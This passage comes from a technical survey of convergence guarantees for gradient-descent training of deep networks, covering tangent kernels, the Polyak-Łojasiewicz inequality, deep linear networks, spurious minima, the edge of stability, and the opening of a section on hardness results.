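# Convergence guarantees for training deep networks: lazy training and feature learning

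## What would it mean to guarantee that training succeeds?

A convergence guarantee for a neural network is a theorem that bounds how far the error can remain from its lowest possible value, given the network, a set of training examples and a rule for changing the weights. Practitioners train networks without such guarantees. Gradient descent, the rule behind nearly all deep learning, usually drives the error on the training examples close to zero, even when the labels are random. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, recall a 2016 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the true labels with random ones and the networks still fitted them. This has been much harder to explain than to observe. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that anyone can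 record every weight and gradient during training, but the process is hard to understand because the weights all change together and each one alters the effect of the others.

The first general proofs appeared in 2018 and 2019. They cover networks so wide that the weights barely move from their random starting values, a regime now called lazy training. Feature learning, in which the inner layers learn to compute new quantities from the data, is harder to analyse. Guarantees that allow for it also first appeared in 2018, but most concern networks with a single hidden layer, infinitely wide networks or other simplified models. Both lines of work use the same few definitions and one equation.

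### Networks, losses and gradient descent

A layered network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and passes it through L layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every entry. The last layer only multiplies. With h₀ = x,

h_k = σ(W_k h_{k−1}) for k = 1, …, L−1, and f(x; w) = W_L h_{L−1}.

A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of a hidden layer are its neurons, their number is the width m, and their values on a given input are the features. We write w for the list of all p weights in the network. Theorists usually also multiply each layer by a constant, and much of the theory depends on it. For example, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) divide by the square root of the width in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized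 non-linear systems and neural networks*.

The training set consists of n inputs x₁, …, x_n with labels y₁, …, y_n. The residual r is the vector of errors, with entries r_i = f(x_i; w) − y_i, and the training loss is

ℓ(w) = ½ ‖r‖² = ½ Σ r_i².

Gradient descent repeatedly updates the weights w by w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w), where η is the step size and ∇ℓ is the gradient, the vector of derivatives of the loss ℓ with respect to the weights. Practitioners mostly estimate the gradient from a few examples at a time (stochastic gradient descent). Theorists often let the step size shrink to zero, which turns the steps into a continuous motion called gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇ℓ(w).

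Both procedures stop at a stationary point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. This point may be a global minimum, where the loss takes its lowest possible value, or a local minimum, where no nearby setting has a lower loss. A local minimum is spurious if its loss is higher than at the global minimum. The stationary point may also be a saddle, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

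The difficulty of the problem depends on which weights are trained. Freezing the hidden layers and training only W_L makes the features constant, the output linear in the trained weights, and the squared loss convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum, and textbook theory covers this case. Du and colleagues note that the loss is already non-convex if one instead freezes the output layer of a two-layer ReLU network and trains the hidden layer. Joint training, as in ordinary backpropagation, updates the weights of all layers at every step. The output then contains products of weights that are all changing, and a change in one layer rescales the gradient in the next.

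### The residual equation

It helps to stop following the weights, of which there may be billions, and to follow the n errors instead. Let J be the matrix whose i-th row is the gradient of the output f(x_i; w) with respect to the weights, so that J has n rows and p columns. By the chain rule ∇ℓ = Jᵀr. Under gradient flow the weights therefore move with velocity −Jᵀr, and the residual changes at the rate J times that velocity:

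dr/dt = −J Jᵀ r = −K(t) r.

The n-by-n matrix K = J Jᵀ is the tangent kernel on the training set. Its entry K_ij is the inner product of the output's gradients on examples i and j, and it measures how far a step that corrects the error on example j also shifts the output on example i. The derivation uses nothing about the architecture beyond differentiability. (The ReLU has a kink at zero, which proofs must handle with some care.)

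If K were constant this would be a linear equation with the solution r(t) = e^{−Kt} r(0), and each component of the error would decay at its own fixed rate. In general K depends on the weights, and the weights depend on the whole history of r. One bound survives. K is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues; write λ(t) for the smallest. Then

dℓ/dt = −rᵀ K r ≤ −λ(t) ‖r‖² = −2 λ(t) ℓ,

and so ℓ(t) ≤ ℓ(0) exp(−2 ∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds). The loss falls at least as fast as the smallest eigenvalue allows. If λ(t) never drops below some λ > 0, the loss decays exponentially, at least as fast as e^{−2λt}. If λ(t) shrinks so quickly that the integral stays finite, the bound levels off above zero and proves nothing about the final loss.

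The smallest eigenvalue λ of K can be positive only if the network has at least as many weights as training examples, because the rank of K cannot exceed the number of weights, p. Two identical inputs also make K singular, because they give it two identical rows. This is as it should be, since no network can give one input two different labels. When there are more weights than examples, λ is usually positive. Liu and colleagues argue heuristically, by counting dimensions, that the weight settings where K loses rank should form a set with p − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the whole weight space. This heuristic applies to generic functions and can fail for deep networks because of their layered structure.

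### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality

Optimisers had a name for this kind of bound before deep learning theorists needed one. A loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality on a region if there is a constant μ > 0 such that everywhere in the region

½ ‖∇ℓ(w)‖² ≥ μ (ℓ(w) − ℓ*),

where ℓ* is the minimum loss. In words, the gradient may be small only where the loss is nearly as low as it can go. Polyak and Łojasiewicz each published the condition in 1963, one in Russian and the other in French, and Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, revived it under its present name.

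It follows from the tangent kernel in one line. Since ∇ℓ = Jᵀr,

½ ‖∇ℓ‖² = ½ rᵀ K r ≥ ½ λ ‖r‖² = λ ℓ.

The squared loss therefore satisfies the inequality with μ = λ and ℓ* = 0 wherever the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least λ > 0. Liu and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If K is singular at some setting of the weights, then for some choice of labels the residual r there is nonzero but Kr = 0, so the gradient vanishes at a positive loss. A guarantee for every possible labelling thus requires K to have full rank.

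Where the PL inequality holds, every stationary point is a global minimum, because a zero gradient forces ℓ = ℓ*. Under gradient flow, the gap ℓ − ℓ* shrinks at least as fast as e^{−2μt}. For gradient descent with finite steps, if the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, a step of size 1/β lowers the loss by at least ‖∇ℓ‖²/(2β). Under the PL inequality, each such step therefore multiplies the gap by at most 1 − μ/β. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) also proves that the iterates converge at an exponential rate, though not necessarily to a unique minimiser. These results don't require convexity. For example, x² + 3 sin² x satisfies the inequality but is not convex.

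*The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2026) lists two limitations among the criticisms its authors' work received. First, the constant μ can be tiny. Francis Bach objected in 2015 that the exponential rate might then give slower progress, over any reasonable number of steps, than the asymptotically slower rate that theory already gives for convex functions. Second, the inequality cannot hold over the whole weight space of a standard neural network, because such networks have stationary points that are not global minima.

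The second catch is less serious than it sounds, because the inequality only has to hold along the path training takes, and that path is short. When ℓ* = 0, gradient flow moves the weights at speed ‖∇ℓ‖, while √ℓ falls at a rate of at least √(μ/2) times that speed, so the weights travel at most √(2ℓ(0)/μ) in total. If the inequality holds in a ball of that radius around the starting point, the flow stays in the ball and must reach zero loss. Liu and colleagues prove a version for gradient descent with finite steps, in which the ball has a radius of order 1/μ and the existence of a global minimum inside it is proved rather than assumed. Most convergence proofs for very wide networks work by showing that λ is positive at the start and stays positive throughout such a ball.

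### A network with two weights

The smallest network with two layers has one weight in each, a and b, and no σ. For the input 1 and the label 1, the output is ab, the residual is r = ab − 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Almost everything that makes joint training awkward already appears in this case, which Wendin and Altafini (2025) work through for a general label in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*.

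The gradient of the output is (b, a), so the tangent kernel is the single number K = a² + b², and the residual equation is dr/dt = −(a² + b²) r. The minima form the hyperbola ab = 1, which contains the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The loss is ½ at the origin, which is halfway between these two points. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so the loss is not convex.

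The loss is not convex near a minimum either. The point (1 + ε, 1/(1 + ε)) is also a minimum, as close to (1, 1) as one likes, but halfway between the two ab is 1 + ε²/(4(1 + ε)), not 1, so the midpoint is not a minimum. Liu and colleagues generalise this argument. Over-parameterised models have surfaces of minima that are usually curved, and the loss cannot be convex in any neighbourhood of a curved set of minima.

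At the origin K = 0 and the gradient vanishes, so training that starts there stays there at loss ½. K is zero nowhere else, which matches the dimension count, since with p = 2 and n = 1 the singular set should have two dimensions fewer than the plane. The origin is a saddle because the loss falls along (1, 1) and rises along (1, −1), and there are no spurious local minima. Training can still converge to the saddle from other starting points. If b = −a, the flow reduces to da/dt = −a(1 + a²), and both weights converge to zero.

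Gradient flow succeeds from every other start. For most of them, this follows from the conservation of Q = a² − b². The kernel a² + b² is always at least |Q|, so whenever the two weights start with different magnitudes, the loss decays at least as fast as e^{−2|Q|t}. If they start equal, at a = b = s with s small, Q is zero and the bound no longer guarantees decay, but the flow still converges to a minimum. In this case ds/dt = s(1 − s²), so s grows roughly like eᵗ until it nears 1. The loss hardly changes while the weights are near the saddle, which lasts for a time of about log(1/s), where s is the initial value.

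With finite steps, the conservation law holds only approximately, and convergence depends on the step size η. One step of gradient descent turns r into (1 − ηK) r + η² ab r². Near a minimum the last term is negligible, so the error shrinks only if η < 2/K. At a minimum K equals √(Q² + 4), which is also the largest curvature of the loss there. (*Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) gives the same link between Q and curvature but prints twice this value, although the diagonal of its own matrix of second derivatives sums to √(Q² + 4).) The flattest minima are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where K = 2 and η must be below 1. A flow that starts at (3, 0) ends at a minimum with K ≈ 9.2, where η must be below about 0.22. Extending a theorem about gradient flow to gradient descent requires controlling these effects of step size.

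### Four claims that share a name

"Global convergence" means reaching the lowest possible value of the loss. Papers use this phrase, or similar ones, for claims of very different strength.

One claim, that every stationary point is a global minimum, concerns the shape of the loss rather than training. The two-weight network violates it at the origin, so results for neural networks tend to allow exceptions. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, proves such a result for a broad family of architectures that includes transformers, the design behind today's language models. If one layer near the output has more neurons than n times the number of outputs, then all stationary points outside a set of measure zero (a set with no volume) are global minima. Wang rightly describes this as "a landscape statement rather than a direct optimization guarantee",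 because a single isolated point has no volume but can still be a spurious local minimum that attracts every start in the region around it. For training itself, Wang proves that gradient descent reaches a neighbourhood of a stationary point. The smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel stays positive at each step, but it may decay along the way, which can weaken the guarantee through the integral in the bound above.

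Another claim is that if training converges, it ends at a global minimum. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) proves this for networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite width, when the starting weights are suitably spread out. Stationary points that are not global minima exist in this setting, but gradient flow avoids them. Chizat and Bach call the result nonquantitative. It gives no convergence rate and no width at which a finite network comes close to the limit. It also leaves open whether the flow converges at all.

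A guarantee that training converges to zero loss at a stated rate is much more useful, when it can be proved. Du and colleagues prove one for a two-layer ReLU network whose output weights stay fixed at random signs while gradient flow trains the hidden layer. If the width exceeds a certain polynomial in n, then with high probability ‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^{−λ₀t} ‖r(0)‖², where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel that the network would have at infinite width. They show that λ(t) never falls below λ₀/2, and the bound then follows from the residual equation. Such a guarantee applies to the starting points it specifies, so there may still be bad stationary points elsewhere. For example, the two-weight network converges exponentially from (3, 0) even though it has a saddle.

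Even when all of these are true of the training loss, training may not reach the best expected loss. Expected loss is the average of ½(f(x; w) − y)² over new examples from the same source, and it is what most users care about. Suppose the two-weight network takes an input, so that f(x) = abx, and is trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1. Every minimum computes f(x) = x and has zero training loss, whether the true rule is y = x or y = x². The network is right everywhere under the first rule, but under the second it is wrong at x = 2, where it outputs 2 and the answer is 4.

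More data narrows the gap in practice, but zero training loss alone never closes it, and the random-label experiment shows why. The theorem of Du and colleagues assumes that no two inputs are parallel and that the labels are bounded, but it doesn't assume any relationship between labels and inputs. If each label is chosen by a coin toss, the theorem still guarantees a perfect fit, though no predictor can beat guessing on the next toss. Du and colleagues also observe that training only the hidden layer and training only the output layer can both bring the loss to zero while producing different functions, so a perfect fit does not determine the predictions on new inputs.

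The loss in Chizat and Bach's theorem can be an average over the whole data distribution, in which case the theorem is about expected loss. But the flow then follows the exact gradient of the expected loss, which can't be computed from a finite training set. To guarantee low expected loss for a network trained on n examples, we have to assume something about how the labels depend on the inputs, and then show that, among all the weight settings that fit the examples, training finds one consistent with that assumption.

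## What goes wrong when all layers are trained at once?

Most of the difficulties of joint training already appear in deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear function σ and compute f(x; w) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x. Such a network can only represent functions that a single matrix could, but its training loss is a polynomial in which weights from different layers are multiplied together, and this loss is non-convex with two or more layers. Theorists use these networks to study the difficulties caused by stacking layers separately from those caused by σ.

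### Saddles and plateaus

In 1989 Baldi and Hornik conjectured that deep linear networks have no spurious local minima under the squared loss. Kawaguchi's *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) proved this for any depth and any widths, assuming that certain matrices built from the data have full rank and distinct eigenvalues. Under these assumptions, every stationary point that is not a global minimum is a saddle. Laurent and von Brecht's *Deep linear neural networks with arbitrary loss* (2017) extends the result to every differentiable convex loss, provided that each hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. The loss must be differentiable because a convex loss with a kink can produce a spurious local minimum even with only two layers.

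These theorems do not establish how long training takes. Gradient descent slows down near a saddle, and some saddles are much flatter than others. Kawaguchi showed that with two weight matrices, the loss at every saddle curves downward in at least one direction. With three or more, some saddles have no such direction, so an algorithm that uses curvature to find an escape direction cannot find one there.

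A chain of single weights shows how depth changes the saddle at the origin. Suppose L ≥ 2 weights multiply an input of 1 to fit a label of 1, so the loss is ½(w₁w₂⋯w_L − 1)². The origin is a saddle for every such L. For L = 2, the loss near it is about ½ − w₁w₂, which curves downward along w₁ = w₂. For L = 3, the loss is about ½ − w₁w₂w₃, so all second derivatives vanish at the origin and the loss falls only with the cube of the distance from it.

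Suppose that all L weights start at the same small value s. By symmetry they stay equal, and under gradient flow their common value a obeys

da/dt = a^{L−1}(1 − a^L).

While a is small, the last factor is close to 1, so da/dt ≈ a^{L−1}. Integrating this from a = s shows that leaving the plateau takes a time of about s^{2−L}/(L−2) when L ≥ 3. For s = 0.1, this is roughly 10 for L = 3, 333 for L = 5 and 12.5 million for L = 10, and the loss stays close to ½ for nearly all of that time. For L = 2, the time is only about 2.3. The starting value matters as much as the depth. For L = 10, raising s from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the time from 12.5 million to about 32.

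For chains, random starting weights do no better than equal ones, as Shamir (2018) proved in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*. The theorem covers Xavier initialisation, a common rule that here means drawing each weight independently with mean zero and variance one. With probability exponentially close to one, gradient descent then needs a number of steps exponential in L to come within a fixed distance of the minimum loss. This holds even for step sizes that grow exponentially with L.

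This happens because a product of many such numbers is usually tiny. The average magnitude of a standard Gaussian is about 0.8, so the average magnitude of a product of 50 of them is about 0.00001. The average square is still 1, because a few products are enormous. The gradient for one weight is the residual times the product of all the other weights, so it is usually tiny too. Most of the proof shows that the gradient stays tiny throughout a region around the starting point, which the weights need exponentially many steps to leave.

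Starting every weight near 1 keeps the initial product from vanishing, but training slows down again if the label is −1, because the product has to pass through zero. Gradient flow conserves the difference between the squares of any two weights in the chain, as it does in the two-weight network. If one weight starts at 0.9 and the others at 1, the others have shrunk to √0.19, or about 0.44, by the time the first reaches zero. The tangent kernel at that moment is 0.19^{L−1}, which is 0.036 for L = 3 and about 0.0000003 for L = 10. Shamir proved that the number of steps needed again grows exponentially with L, and that slightly more than exponentially many steps are enough.

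It is less clear how far this carries over to wider layers. A single number can't change sign without passing through zero, but a matrix can usually move around any particular bad point. Shamir ran gradient descent on products of two to eight 25-by-25 matrices, with minus the identity as the target and 50 runs per setting. The number of steps appeared to grow exponentially with depth both under Xavier initialisation and when each matrix started at the identity plus very small noise. With larger noise around the identity, this growth disappeared. In experiments with other objectives, Shamir found that exponential times were not particularly common. The theorem therefore rules out a general claim that deep linear networks train quickly from standard random starts, though the problem may never arise in most wide networks.

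### Starts that avoid the plateau

To guarantee convergence for deep linear networks, a proof has to show that the product of the layers stays away from the flat region. *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Arora, Golowich and colleagues, 2018) gives two conditions on the starting weights that ensure this. It assumes that the inputs are whitened, meaning transformed so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally large on average. Up to a constant, the training loss is then half the squared distance between the product W = W_L⋯W₁ and a target matrix Φ.

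One condition, called a deficiency margin, is that W must start closer to Φ, by at least some c > 0, than any matrix of less than full rank is. For a chain of single weights with a positive target, this means that the product must start at a value of at least c. The other condition is that neighbouring layers must be approximately balanced, with W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} close to W_jW_jᵀ. Balanced layers have nearly the same nonzero singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions), so no layer is much weaker than the rest.

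With a small enough step size, the loss never rises, so W never moves farther from Φ, and the smallest singular value of W never drops below c. Because the layers stay balanced, the smallest singular value of each layer stays at about c^{1/L} or more. The matrix that corresponds to the tangent kernel therefore has no eigenvalue below about c^{2(L−1)/L}, so the loss decays exponentially. Neither condition alone guarantees convergence.

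The deficiency margin is a strong requirement when there are many outputs. With a single output, Φ is a vector, and a tiny random W meets the requirement about half the time, roughly when it points towards Φ rather than away from it. Starting with tiny weights also makes the layers nearly balanced, but it makes c small and the guaranteed rate slow. Arora and colleagues could not say how often the margin and balance conditions both hold when each layer is drawn independently, as is usual. They proposed drawing the whole product at random instead and splitting it evenly among the layers.

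They tested this on a regression problem with 2,565 examples and 128 features, using hidden layers of width 32. With the usual independent Gaussian layers, a three-layer network converged within a few hundred steps for a range of initial scales. An eight-layer network did so only for a narrow range of scales, and outside that range training often failed to finish within a million steps. With the balanced start, both networks converged quickly at almost every scale tried. The theorem guarantees only much slower convergence. For L = 3, a target of norm 1 and c = 0.5, it permits a step size of at most about 0.0000006, so reducing the loss a thousandfold would take tens of millions of steps.

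Wider layers can also avoid the problem. In *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020) compared Gaussian starting matrices with orthogonal ones, which preserve the length of every vector up to a fixed scale. A Gaussian matrix of width m preserves length only on average. The typical length shrinks by a fraction of order 1/m per layer, which compounds over L layers to a factor of roughly e^{−cL/m} for some positive constant c. Hu and colleagues proved that if all layers are substantially narrower than the depth, the training loss under Gaussian initialization stays close to its initial value for a number of steps exponential in a power of L. An earlier theorem by Du and Hu guarantees fast convergence once the width exceeds a multiple of the depth, so a width proportional to depth is nearly the minimum required.

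With orthogonal initialization, the required width depends on the data but not on the depth. Hu and colleagues trained networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths up to 700, and the boundary between success and failure matched both predictions. Training can still fail if the network is too narrow. As Shamir noted, orthogonal initialization at width 1 sets every weight to 1 or −1, and gradient descent can then fail to converge if the product of the weights has the wrong sign.

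### Spurious minima in nonlinear networks

The theorem that all local minima are global no longer holds once σ is back in the network. Kawaguchi extended it to ReLU networks only by assuming that each path through the network switches on or off at random, independently of the input and the weights. In a real ReLU network, the input and the weights determine which neurons are on. For example, a single ReLU with weight w, input 1 and label 1 has the loss ½(max(w, 0) − 1)², which is ½ for every negative w. Every negative w is a spurious local minimum, since no small change to it lowers the loss.

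The failure in that example could be blamed on a bad starting point, because it relies on a neuron that is never active. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies a setting that rules out most such explanations. A "teacher" network, a sum of k ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length one, generates the labels, and a "student" network of the same form is trained to match it. The inputs are Gaussian and training minimises the exact expected loss, so neither the data nor the size of the training set can be at fault. A student with k neurons can represent the teacher exactly, so zero loss is achievable.

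For each pair of sizes up to 20, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts until the gradient almost vanished. No run ended with a loss between 0.001 and 0.01, so successes and failures were easy to tell apart. For almost every failed run, they then proved that a true local minimum lies near the point where it stopped. At such a point, the gradient is very small, the loss curves upward in every direction by at least a known amount, and the third derivatives are bounded. These facts imply that the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the point than at the point itself, so there must be a local minimum inside the sphere. A computer checked the inequalities using arithmetic with guaranteed precision to rule out rounding errors.

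| Teacher neurons | Runs that ended near a spurious minimum, student of equal size | Same, student with one extra neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

The smallest teacher for which Safran and Shamir found spurious minima had 6 neurons, and 0.3% of runs got stuck in them. With 20 neurons, 94% did. When the student had at least two more neurons than the teacher, no runs got stuck, for students of up to 20 neurons. The growth in the right-hand column suggests that a fixed number of extra neurons may not be enough for larger teachers. Safran and Shamir also showed that the minima survive small changes to the teacher, so in high dimension nearly all random teachers of these sizes have them.

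The loss at the minima found was fairly low, averaging 0.025 for 6 neurons and 0.033 for 20. The best linear model with a constant term would have a loss of about 0.27 and 0.91 respectively, so the trapped students had still learned most of the teacher. However, a guarantee of global convergence requires the gap to the global minimum to close completely.

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, explain why one more neuron helps so much by studying what happens when one neuron is split into two that point in the same direction and add up to the original. The network still computes the same function, but the two new neurons can move separately. Under a technical condition on the sizes of the neurons, which they checked empirically, for any minimum that is not global, some split turns it into a saddle point from which the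 loss can decrease.

Adding neurons to the student also makes the expected loss harder to analyse near its global minima. When student and teacher have equal size, the loss is strongly convex near each global minimum, with curvature of at least ¼ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.09 in every direction. With one or more extra neurons, it isn't locally convex there, and Safran and colleagues proved that the PL inequality also fails, even arbitrarily close to a global minimum. So a few extra neurons can make training more likely to succeed in practice, but the standard proof of exponential convergence no longer applies.

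Very wide networks still have spurious minima of the training loss. In *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) constructed them for two-layer ReLU networks of any width of at least two, on any dataset with distinct inputs and scalar outputs that a linear model cannot fit exactly. The construction uses bias terms, constants added to a neuron's input before σ. If the biases are large enough, every hidden neuron is active on every training example, and the network acts as a linear model. Yun and colleagues set the remaining weights so that the network computes the best linear fit. Small changes to the weights keep every neuron active, so the network stays linear and its loss cannot decrease. Other weights achieve a strictly lower loss by making some neurons inactive on part of the data.

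This works even when σ has slope 1 on one side of zero and 1.001 on the other, so even a tiny change in slope is enough to lose the property that holds for linear networks. Smooth activations such as the sigmoid and tanh have no exactly linear pieces, and an older theorem appeared to show that sufficiently wide two-layer sigmoid networks have no spurious minima. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) describes an attempt to extend that theorem to deeper networks. They proved that there are no spurious minima with one or two training examples, but the argument failed with three, which led them to a counterexample that also refuted the original theorem.

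Ding and colleagues' main result is that, for almost all inputs, some labels create a spurious minimum. It holds for most smooth activations, any depth, and any width as long as the last hidden layer has at least two neurons. However, it requires the input dimension to be smaller than about the square root of the number of training examples, and the bad labels may be so exceptional that random data would never produce them. For two-layer sigmoid networks with one-dimensional inputs and at least five examples, Ding and colleagues ruled out this second limitation by showing that the bad labels fill a set of positive volume, even when the network has more neurons than examples.

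Existence proofs of this kind do not show how often training ends at such a point. Of these studies, only Safran and Shamir measured this. Ding and colleagues conclude that over-parameterised networks need not be hard to train, but that the absence of spurious minima may not be why they are easy. The tangent kernel K suggests a different explanation. K is singular at every stationary point with a positive loss, so training avoids all of these points, whether saddles or spurious minima, if it stays where K's smallest eigenvalue is bounded away from zero. The hard part is proving that training stays there when every layer changes.

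### Why the layers cannot be controlled one at a time

In a layered network with one output, the gradient with respect to a weight matrix W_k is a product of two vectors. One is h_{k−1}(x), the features that enter the layer. The other, b_k(x), is the derivative of the output with respect to the numbers that layer k passes to σ, or to the output itself in the last layer. Backpropagation computes it from the top down. The tangent kernel is therefore a sum over layers:

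K_ij = Σ_k ⟨h_{k−1}(x_i), h_{k−1}(x_j)⟩ · ⟨b_k(x_i), b_k(x_j)⟩.

Hu and colleagues use the version for deep linear networks, in which h_{k−1} is the product of all the layers below layer k, applied to x, and b_k comes from the product of all the layers above it. Each layer's contribution therefore depends on every layer except that one. In a ReLU network, b_k also depends on which neurons are active, and therefore on layer k and the layers below it.

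None of the terms in the sum has a negative eigenvalue, so it would be enough to keep one of them at full rank. The last layer's term looks like the easiest choice. Since b_L = 1, it consists of the inner products between the examples' features in the last hidden layer. It has full rank when those n feature vectors are linearly independent, which is usually true at random initialization if the layer has enough neurons and σ is nonlinear. If only the last layer were trained, the features would never change and the proof would be finished. In joint training, changes in the lower layers also change the features and could make them linearly dependent. Ruling this out requires a bound on how far the lower layers' weights move. But their gradients contain W_L, which is also changing, and are proportional to the residual, which shrinks quickly only if the kernel keeps its full rank. The argument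 is circular because the bound relies on the full rank it is meant to establish.

A full-rank kernel at the start does not guarantee that the loss reaches zero, because the kernel can lose its rank during training. For example, in a chain of three weights that all start at 1, with the label −1, the kernel starts at K = 3. The weights stay equal, and their common value a shrinks towards zero roughly like 1/t, so K = 3a⁴ shrinks roughly like 1/t⁴. The integral of K over all time is log 2, so the residual only halves, from 2 to 1, and training converges to the saddle, where the loss is ½.

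Proofs avoid this circularity by bounding all the quantities together, by induction on the training step. Hu and colleagues maintain three statements at every step: the loss has decayed exponentially so far, no layer has moved far, and every product of consecutive layers (other than the full product) is still within about ten per cent of its initial scale. Because the loss has decayed, the gradients have been small and the layers have moved little. The products are therefore nearly unchanged, so the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is roughly preserved and the next step lowers the loss again.

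Small changes to individual layers compound with depth. If every layer changes by a relative amount δ, a product of L layers can change by up to (1 + δ)^L − 1. A 1% change per layer can therefore change the product by about 10% over ten layers and 170% over a hundred. To limit the change in the product, each layer can change only by a fraction of order 1/L, so a bound that is more than enough for one layer alone is too loose for the whole stack. In the proof by Hu and colleagues, sufficient width makes the required movement small relative to the size of the weights.

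Joint training also makes the layers statistically dependent on one another. At initialization they are independent random matrices, so a proof can average over one layer while holding the others fixed. After a single step, every layer depends on the same training data and on the initial values of all the others. Estimates that hold for independent random matrices may no longer hold, so most proofs show that the trained matrices stay close to the initial ones.

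### When the step size is too large

All of this would remain if training were a continuous flow. Real gradient descent takes finite steps, and the textbook descent argument needs the constant β that limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. A step of size η then lowers the loss by at least

η(1 − βη/2) ‖∇ℓ‖²,

which is positive as long as η < 2/β. The losses of layered networks generally have no such constant that holds for all weights. Multiplying the layers makes the loss a polynomial of high degree, or something that grows like one, and its curvature increases without limit as the weights grow.

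In a chain of ten weights with the label 1, the largest curvature at the minimum where all weights equal 1 is 10, so gradient descent converges near that point with any step size below 0.2. If the step size is 0.1 but all the weights start at 1.5, their product is about 58 and the gradient for each weight is about 2,180. A single step then moves every weight to about −216. The next step is even larger, and training diverges.

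Starting at a low loss does not prevent this. In the two-weight network, the point a = 100, b = 0.0101 has a product of 1.01 and a loss of 0.00005. The curvature there is about 10,000, so one step with a step size of 0.1 raises the loss to about 50. This is why Arora and colleagues need balanced layers. They note that under a deficiency margin, every stationary point with a loss no higher than the starting loss is a global minimum, but gradient descent can still diverge when the layers are unbalanced.

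Wang weakens the assumption by replacing the global constant with a bound that grows polynomially with the size of the weights. A more common approach is to show that the weights stay in a bounded region and to choose η small enough for the largest curvature there. The resulting theorems are valid, but they often require step sizes far smaller than those used in practice, as in the example of 0.0000006 above.

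At practical step sizes, gradient descent behaves in a way that the textbook argument does not cover. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues documented this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). They trained networks with gradient descent on the full training set and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction. Sharpness tended to rise until it reached about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovered there. With a step size of 0.01, it would settle near 200. Simon and colleagues list this "edge of stability" among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

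The descent argument fails once the curvature reaches 2/η. As in the two-weight network, the error near a minimum shrinks only if the curvature is below this value. Above it, the weights overshoot the minimum by more at each step, and on a quadratic loss they would diverge. In the networks that Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained, the loss fluctuated over short periods but kept falling over longer ones.

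In the two-weight network, the swings can limit themselves. One step of gradient descent multiplies the imbalance Q = a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r², so as long as ηr is not too large, every step with a nonzero error makes the weights more balanced and the nearby minima flatter. Starting from (3, 0), gradient flow ends at a minimum with curvature 9.2, which is too sharp for gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 to settle into. Gradient descent with that step size first raises the loss from 0.5 to about 1.15. Then, as Q shrinks, it converges to a different minimum with curvature about 5.7.

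Cohen, Damian and colleagues later described this effect for general networks in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024). They average out the oscillations and derive a differential equation, the central flow, for the smoothed path of the weights. This flow follows the gradient of the loss plus an extra term that lowers the sharpness just enough to keep it from rising past 2/η. In their experiments, the equation closely predicts the path of real training. But the derivation is heuristic, so it doesn't prove a bound on how high the loss can climb during the oscillations or on how quickly it falls between them. A convergence proof would need such bounds to replace the descent argument.

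## Do hardness theorems rule out a general guarantee?

Saddles, spurious minima and unstable steps are obstacles for gradient descent that a better algorithm might avoid. Hardness theorems from complexity theory rule out certain guarantees for every training method that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Some of these theorems concern fitting a given training set, and others concern predicting the labels of new examples. A guarantee can still hold under suitable assumptions, though.

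### Fitting a given training set

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it, so a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would solve every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988) concerns a network with d binary inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron outputs +1 if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. The problem is to decide whether any weights classify every training example correctly.

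Each hidden neuron divides the input space in two with a plane. Suppose for now that the output neuron must compute AND, so that it outputs +1 exactly when both hidden neurons do. Every positive example must then lie on the positive side of both planes, and every negative example must lie on the negative side of at least one.

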